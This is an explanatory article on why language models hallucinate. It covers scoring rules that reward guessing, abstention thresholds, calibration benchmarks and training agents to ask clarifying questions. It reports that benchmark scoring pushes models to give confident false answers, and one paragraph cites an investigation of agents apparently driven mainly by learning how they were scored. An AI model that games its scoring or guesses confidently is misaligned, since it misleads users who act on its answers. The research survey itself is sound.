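Language models often state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so a model that learns to maximise its score will guess.

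"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | With a 50% threshold (penalty 1) | With a 75% threshold (penalty 3) |
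|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four benchmarks that dominate public rankings. It adds that a benchmark's scoring directly shapes a model's behaviour when developers also use it for training.

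When a scoring system rewards guessing, a model that guesses is handling its uncertainty well by that standard, because guessing maximizes expected utility for anyone who wants only a high score. The user has a different goal and may act on a false answer. Whether an answer is reckless therefore depends on whose utility is being considered.

Some errors start earlier in training. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Yet predicting text also rewards accurate probabilities, and this training led GPT-4's confidence to match its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. Later reinforcement learning weakened that match.

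An agent may also try to reduce its uncertainty about how it is scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July incident in which the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how they were scored.

### Abstaining without weighing the odds

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and apply the scoring rule to that estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success.

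*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in 12 versions of four small open models, using trivia questions with a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when a model that followed the rule should have abstained more, so the high rate could easily be mistaken for caution.

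Without the extra line, some models declined a question at a lower threshold and then answered it at a higher one. Declining at a 50% threshold implies confidence of at most 50%, but answering at 90% implies confidence above 90%. No fixed belief could justify one model's decisions on up to 40% of questions. Such decisions are inconsistent, much like the circular preferences in a money pump.

Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. This suggests they had trouble both estimating probabilities and acting on them. Larger models may do better. According to Moon, a later test by Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds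 of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence affects whether it answers or abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option to abstain. Its analysis separates the effect of confidence from that of the question's difficulty and subject, in case a model abstains on certain kinds of question regardless of its confidence. Moon's review of the research reports that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it.

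*PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training models to reason makes them worse at declining questions they can't answer. This challenges the idea that agents automatically get better at handling uncertainty as they become more intelligent.

### Whether stated confidence matches success

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a 70% probability of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration by asking 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and having them give the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of books, and facts the models could not look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

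The test used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always saying "25%" gives an average of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

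The comparison with humans is weak because it relies on one person who had a minute per question. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. But the five worst results show that a model can answer reasonably well and still mislead people about how much to trust it. Within each generation, larger models scored better, although some newer models did worse than older ones.

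The gap between predicted and actual success is much bigger on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also gave its probability of settling each one. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

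The model produced nine new results in research mathematics, an impressive total, but it forecast its own success poorly. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. Its estimates were still somewhat informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to choose which problem to try first, but not to decide whether a problem is worth trying.

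The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. If a model overrates some problems and underrates others, the problems it rates above 50% will include many it overrates and leave out many it underrates. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence about estimates below 50%, that some problems had similar solutions, and that they tested only one model.

A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to the information inside it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So a model that sounds overconfident may still have a good internal estimate that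 its training hasn't connected to what it says.

### Asking before acting

Unlike abstaining, asking a question can reduce a model's uncertainty. Good's theorem favours asking if the answer is free and could change what the model does. In practice, models often don't ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, especially late in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests this is because developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one.

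Models also differ in how they handle missing information. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from the instructions for long tasks, gave five leading models a tool for asking the user about it, and measured how often each model asked and how much each question improved its results. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the models used widely different strategies on the 285 incomplete tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable systems settle on one way of dealing with missing information.

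Telling a model to ask doesn't solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They then trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model gives to the correct answer. If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. New but irrelevant information earns no such reward, so this reward resembles the value of the walker's weather forecast more than curiosity for its own sake.

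Their model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it outperformed a larger competitor on three tests. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar success in software engineering. A model with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Training rewarded the model for asking questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer.

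In both cases the researchers rewarded asking well, so the results show that training can produce the habit but don't show that a capable agent would develop it unaided. The software model also questioned a simulated user before starting work, whereas a real user might not know the answer or might change their mind halfway through.
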